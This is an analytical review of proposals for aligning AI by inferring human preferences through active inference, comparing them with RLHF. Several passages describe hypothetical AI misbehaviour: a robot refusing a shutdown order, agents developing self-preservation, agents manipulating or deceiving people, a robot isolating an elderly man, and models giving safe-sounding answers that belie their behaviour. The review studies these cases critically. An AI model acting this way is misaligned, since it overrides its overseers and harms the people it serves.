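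## Could an AI system be aligned by learning human preferences in this form?

In most of the simulations described so far, the researchers wrote the shared preferences into the agents. An AI system that serves people would have to learn what they want. Da Costa and colleagues propose that it infer a person's whole generative model, which in their version of active inference includes the person's preferences, and then act to fulfil those preferences.

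They illustrate the idea with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot must not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless that would cause harm, and it must protect itself unless that would conflict with the other two duties.

### The First Law as a formula

The robot's only goal is to keep one person's harm low, where harm is the negative log evidence for that person's model. Its preferences therefore cover a single hidden state:

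G(π) = KL[Q(harm | π) ‖ C(harm)] + E[−ln P(o | harm)]

The first term is the risk and the second is the ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues suggest a C that falls exponentially as harm rises, or one that favours outcomes whose harm is below some threshold.

Suppose harm can be 0, 3 or 6 nats, and C is proportional to exp(−harm). The preferred probabilities are then 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. A plan that never harms the person has a risk of 0.051 nats, while a plan that matches these probabilities, and so harms the person about one time in twenty, has a risk of zero. The robot slightly prefers the harmful plan, just as the hungry animal preferred a likely meal to a certain one. If C is proportional to exp(−3 × harm), the difference shrinks to about 0.0001 nats.

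Da Costa and colleagues also expect the ambiguity term to make the robot curious about people, so that it asks clarifying questions before it acts, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to be content or upset. It can ask and get an answer that is right 90% of the time, or keep quiet and hear nothing in either case. Asking has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats, while keeping quiet has none because the robot can predict the silence with certainty. If the question itself does no harm, a robot that plans one step ahead keeps quiet.

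An explicit reward for information gain would add 0.368 nats to the value of asking the question. A robot that plans recursively would also ask it if the answer could improve the robot's next choice by more than 0.325 nats.

### More than one person

With several people, the robot needs preferences over everyone's harm at once. Da Costa and colleagues suggest multiplying identical, independent preferences:

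C(harm₁, …, harmₙ) = C(harm₁) × … × C(harmₙ)

They describe the choice of this joint distribution as a complex ethical and societal question, and even the simple version involves an ethical choice. If C falls exponentially, the robot adds up the harm to each person in nats. Suppose one person is 99.9% sure that dinner will be on time and another is 80% sure. A late dinner counts as 6.9 nats of harm to the first and 1.6 to the second, so the robot gives the more insistent person's complaint over four times the weight.

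The independence assumption also makes the robot averse to shared accidents. Suppose two people each have a 5% chance of being hurt. If they can only be hurt together, the risk is 0.199 nats higher than if their accidents were independent, although the expected number of injuries is the same. Some people would endorse this aversion, but here it is a by-product of a simplifying assumption.

### Orders, self-protection and manipulation

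On this account, obedience and self-protection don't need separate formulas. The robot starts out indifferent to everything except harm and learns its other preferences from experience. Disobeying people tends to harm them, so it should learn to obey. It might also learn to protect itself, because it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists.

Disobedience counts as harm because it surprises people. If someone is 99% sure the robot will do as they ask, a refusal causes them 4.6 nats of surprise.

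The learning step is doubtful. The FrozenLake agents in Sajid and colleagues' *Active inference* also started without preferences, and some of them came to seek out holes. A robot with a fixed preference for low harm has more guidance than those agents, but nobody has shown that the preferences it learns would keep leading it to low harm.

Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would do what it thinks is best for people even against their explicit orders. They suggest limiting its power to intervene until it understands people well enough. But the robot may also obey when it shouldn't. Suppose a tired driver asks it for the car keys, and refusing causes the driver 4.6 nats of harm. If a crash has a probability of one in 10,000 in the driver's model, it causes 9.2 nats of harm, only twice as much. A robot that minimizes expected harm then hands over the keys unless it thinks a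 crash is more than 50% likely. Making C fall more steeply at high levels of harm would lower this threshold, but somebody would have to choose the slope.

The robot also plans as far ahead as it estimates the person does. If the driver thinks only about tonight, the robot ignores next year's consequences. When there are several people, Da Costa and colleagues expect the robot to use the longest planning horizon among them.

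A robot would apply the same calculation to an order to switch off, so it would have a reason to refuse if it expected people to suffer more without it.

An agent can understand people without being kind to them. Da Costa and colleagues warn that a competitive agent could use a good model of others to manipulate or deceive them, and that even a benevolent one might tell white lies. Albarracin and colleagues demonstrated a related danger in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of agents that gave their partner's payoff a weight of 0.6 and their own 0.4 cooperated in 95% of rounds. When one of these agents played against an agent that predicted its partner's behavior but gave no weight to its partner's payoff, the first agent kept cooperating and earned about five points less per round. Against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated,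 because its design gave it no way to reduce the weight on its partner's payoff.

### Does the risk term make an agent cautious?

Da Costa and colleagues argue that minimising expected free energy makes agents cautious because of the direction of the KL divergence. The risk term weights each outcome by its *predicted* probability, so the risk is high when a plan is likely to lead to an outcome that is improbable under C.

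Suppose a gardening robot can weed by hand or use weedkiller, which may poison the pond:

| | Tidy garden | Untidy garden | Poisoned pond | KL from prediction to C (risk) | KL from C to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.800 | 0.199 | 0.001 | | |
| Weeding by hand | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.092 |
| Weedkiller | 0.760 | 0.190 | 0.050 | 0.148 | 0.046 |

Weeding by hand has the lower risk. The pond alone adds 0.05 × ln 50, or 0.196 nats, to the weedkiller's risk. In the opposite direction, the formula multiplies the same mismatch by only 0.001, so the weedkiller looks better. The claim about direction is therefore correct, but limited.

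But the protection depends on C including the harm and assigning it a low probability. If the robot's outcomes describe only how the garden looks, a poisoned pond counts as a tidy garden. The weedkiller's risk then falls to 0.0003 nats, while weeding by hand stays at 0.105. The robot would also choose the weedkiller if C included the poisoned pond but the robot's model wrongly gave poisoning a probability of 0.001.

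Much of the caution comes from taking the logarithm of C, which an ordinary utility maximiser could also do. The rest of the risk term is a bonus for varied outcomes, which can make the agent less cautious, as in the earlier choice between a dull outcome and a gamble.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

To protect people from harm, the robot has to know their preferences, but behaviour depends on beliefs as well. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella on 88% of mornings. Carrying it costs her 1 nat, and she will see whether it rains either way, so curiosity doesn't affect her choice. The umbrella's advantage is

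chance of rain × (log-preference for dry over wet) − 1

An advantage of 2 nats produces the observed 88% if γ = 1, and very different people can have it:

| Explanation | Believed chance of rain | Preference for dry over wet | Takes the umbrella | After a trusted forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates getting wet | 20% | 15 nats | 88% | 62% |
| Thinks it will rain | 60% | 5 nats | 88% | 38% |
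| Likes getting wet, but plans backwards | 60% | −5 nats | 88% | 38% |

The woman in the last row, the backwards planner, also likes carrying umbrellas, by 1 nat, but she consistently favours the plan that serves her wishes worse. We could distinguish the hater of rain from the pessimist by giving each a forecast she trusts, or by asking how likely she thinks rain is. The pessimist and the backwards planner behave identically whatever they believe about the weather, so no forecast can distinguish them.

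*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this in general. It describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour. Given a suitable planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. So whatever an AI system does, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

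Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is usually not the right one. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, and another is that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the true explanation also gives a false one that is about as simple. This part of the argument is less formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it.

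The observer therefore needs assumptions that behaviour alone can't establish, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. For example, assuming that people usually choose plans that serve their wishes would rule out the backwards planner. Armstrong and Mindermann think people share many such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

Da Costa and colleagues suggest assuming that the other person minimises expected free energy or some other known objective, then inferring their preferences from their behaviour. This is much easier if the robot can also assume that the person shares its model. They point out that computational psychiatrists already fit models to patients' choices this way. But treating expectations as preferences adds another source of error. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes objects that people can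 want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it, as with the neighbour's drumming.

Albarracin and colleagues' agents have a similar problem. They predict a partner's moves from its general tendency to cooperate plus five times the weight it gives to others' payoffs. A tendency of 0 with a weight of 0.6 therefore predicts the same moves as a tendency of 1 with a weight of 0.4. An agent can't tell these two cases apart by playing more rounds of the same game, but it could by playing a game with different payoffs.

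*Inverse Active Sensing* (2020) uses the way people gather information to infer their preferences, such as which diseases a decision-maker considers most important to diagnose correctly. It notes that more than one explanation almost always fits, and computes probabilities for the candidate strategies. An AI system could do the same and ask more questions while several explanations remain likely.

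### Copying acceptable behaviour

Another approach is to copy what people do without separating their beliefs from their preferences. A commenter on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* proposed recording how people make decisions in some area, to obtain a joint distribution of actions and outcomes that those people consider acceptable, if not ideal. An agent would learn to reproduce this distribution by minimising the free energy of the expected future. A second agent would aim for slightly better outcomes while keeping the distribution of actions the same, to prevent drastic measures. The process could then be repeated.

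Keeping the mix of actions fixed limits both the danger and the benefit. Suppose doctors give antibiotics to 70% of patients when only 40% need them. The agent could make sure that everyone who needs antibiotics gets them, but it would still have to give them to another 30% who don't need them. The usual mix of actions also doesn't guarantee safety, because an ordinary action can be disastrous in the wrong situation.

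The commenter conceded that some outcome distributions may be unattainable. Byrnes replied that most human actions, such as the thinking that goes into brainstorming, are invisible, and that innovation requires doing things that aren't in the record.

### Writing preferences in sentences

If preferences are hard to infer, people could state them. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes replacing the tables of numbers A, B, C and D with sentences that a large language model reads and revises. C would state preferences, such as that a solution be simple and pass every test. Many such agents would form a hierarchy, with human values at the top and each level passing preferences down to the next. Errors could spread upwards only if a higher level gave its approval.

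A person could read such an agent's C and object to it, which is an advantage over a table of numbers or a network's weights. But preferences written as sentences don't give each outcome a value in nats, so the language model would have to decide how much honesty or safety to give up for information. Wen has the model evaluate each plan using both splits of G and revise its reasoning until they agree. This could catch a reasoning error but not a false belief or a badly chosen preference, because the two splits agree for any preferences.

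Wen warns that language models trained on written principles may learn to produce safe-sounding answers that don't match their behaviour. The sentences in this design could also sound safe without matching the system's behaviour, and Wen lists as an open problem the assumption that language makes the system transparent. The other open problems are the resources needed to reason in language, pressures that could favour dangerous agents, and bottlenecks as the hierarchy grows. Wen also expects agents to develop forms of self-preservation, and hopes that readable preferences and records will limit them.

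### Legal rules as preferences

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) encodes legal rules by letting C depend on the context. The paper simulates a self-driving car that prefers to move into the right-hand lane. Normally the car may cross a dashed line but not a solid one. When an emergency vehicle approaches, it should move over even if the line is solid.

The car has to infer whether there is an emergency. It initially assigns this a probability of 12.5%, and it hears a siren with probability 87.5% in an emergency and 12.5% otherwise. By Bayes' rule, one siren raises its belief to 50% and a second raises it to 87.5%. The car mildly prefers the right-hand lane in normal conditions and prefers it much more strongly in an emergency. It also strongly prefers not to hear other drivers honk, which they do when it crosses a full line.

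Constant and colleagues ran seven conditions with different combinations of lines and sirens. The car stayed in its lane when the line was full and there was no siren. When there was a siren, it crossed the full line despite the honking. It crossed dashed lines with or without a siren.

This is a working example of one rule overriding another, which a fixed C can't express. But the researchers chose every number to produce the behaviour, and the car learned nothing. The car's preference is to avoid being honked at, rather than to obey the law, so if its model predicted that nobody would honk on an empty road, it would have no reason to respect a full line.

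Constant and colleagues suggest that such a car could learn local norms from how often people follow them. It would then learn what drivers do, which may differ from what the law requires.

### Changing the person

An AI system can also bring a person's preferences closer to its own by changing the person. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that most work on alignment treats human preferences as fixed targets. People have momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and more abstract values, which can conflict. All of these change over time, partly through contact with technology. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed.

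Because harm is defined as surprise, this incentive can be quantified. Suppose an elderly man expects a visitor each day with probability 0.9, and his model stores this as counts of 9 days with a visitor and 1 without. If a robot keeps visitors coming at that rate, his surprise averages about 0.33 nats a day, or roughly 120 nats a year. If it turns every visitor away, his surprise is 2.3 nats on the first day, but he gradually stops expecting anyone, and the year's total is only 40 nats. Within three months, his total surprise is lower than it would have been with visitors, so isolating him is the less harmful plan by this definition.

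Preference overlap can mislead in the same way. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to a quiet house and the man assigns it 0.1, their shared probability is 0.2. If the man comes to prefer quiet as strongly as the robot does, their shared probability rises to 1, even though the robot hasn't changed.

If the robot instead treated his wish for company as a fixed preference of 0.9, separate from what he expects, every lonely day would carry a penalty of 2.3 nats, or 840 over the year. That would protect him, but a C that never changed would be wrong for people whose tastes change for good reasons of their own.

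Kanwal and Tran therefore propose to limit how a system may influence people while it serves them. One limit caps how far a person's expected preferences under the system may differ from those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention, both each day and in total. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would approve of what happened. The isolated man might approve, because he would be judging with the preferences that isolation gave him. The robot would exceed the cap only if the baseline were a life with visitors. Further constraints forbid increasing people's factual errors and favour keeping their options open when their preferences are unclear.

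Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the baseline is a value judgment. They discuss a stricter rule by Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function considered. Doing nothing always passes, so in practice the rule would often recommend it. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to specify.

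### What has been built so far

Da Costa and colleagues call their scheme conceptual. It needs agents that can learn the structure of another agent's model when it differs from their own, and such agents don't exist yet. AXIOM, which they cite as a sign of progress, learns about objects on a screen but doesn't learn anyone's preferences.

| Proposal | Source of the preferences | Tests |
|---|---|---|
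| First Law robot (Da Costa and colleagues) | Inferred from a person's model | None |
| Copying acceptable behaviour (comment on Byrnes's post) | Records of human decisions | None |
| Preferences in sentences (Wen) | Written by people | None, though Wen proposes puzzle-solving experiments |
| Legal rules (Constant and colleagues) | Set by hand | Seven simulated driving conditions |
| Caring about a partner (Albarracin and colleagues) | Known payoffs, with the weight on the partner set by hand | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
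| Learning from experts (Shin and colleagues) | Observations of trained agents | Three simple control tasks |

None of the tests involved inferring what a person wants and then acting on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents even chose their moves directly from the payoffs instead of using their C vectors.

Leading language models in late 2026 learn human preferences differently. Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it with reinforcement learning. The rewards come from human ratings, from other models that judge answers against written principles, and from tasks whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict human ratings, and the language model learns to score well on it. The language model has no C that a person can read, and it doesn't choose its answers by calculating G.

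The mathematics is closer than this suggests. A common version of the method maximises

E[reward] − β KL[π ‖ π₀]

where π is the trained model's distribution over answers and π₀ is its distribution before this stage. The ideal result is proportional to π₀(answer) × exp(reward / β), which has the same form as the habit-based policies in free-energy equilibria. Maximising the score is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the model's answers to this ideal distribution, in the same direction as risk. But the distribution covers answers, not the state of the person who reads them, and the formula gives no credit for finding out what that person wants.

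Preferences are still difficult to infer. A rater who favours a flattering but false answer may have been fooled or may enjoy flattery, and the rating alone doesn't show which. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary of Carroll and colleagues' analysis, this kind of training also prioritises the judgments people make after interacting with the system, which may have changed their minds by then.
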